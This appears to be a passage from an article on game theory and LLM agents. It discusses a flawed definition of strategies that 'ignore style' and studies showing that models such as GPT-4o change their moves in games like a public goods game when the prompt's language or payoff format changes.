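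Glass tries to define what it means for a strategy to ignore style. Two strategies count as equivalent if they treat every strategy in the tournament alike and every strategy treats them alike. A strategy ignores style if it treats equivalent strategies alike. But every strategy in the tournament passes this test, because if it treats two recipients differently, even if only their style differs, those two are by definition not equivalent. Comparing only what the two recipients do as dictators would fix the definition. Slepnev had a similar problem when he tried to define which changes to a program are minor.

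### Changing the prompt instead of the opponent

A model's move can also depend on how someone describes the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares prompts in different languages for games that include a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. GPT-4o's behaviour was extremely sensitive to the language, while Mistral's was stable. Translating the rules doesn't change the game, much as translating a program correctly doesn't change what it does, so the language shouldn't have affected GPT-4o's choices.

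The layout of the payoffs can have a similar effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states the payoffs in sentences, because earlier work by Akata and colleagues had found that a matrix makes the results depend more on format. Using one format throughout makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't make any model less sensitive to format. A player that relies on such a model might change its move because someone turned a list of payoffs into a table, even if its opponent's code stayed the same.
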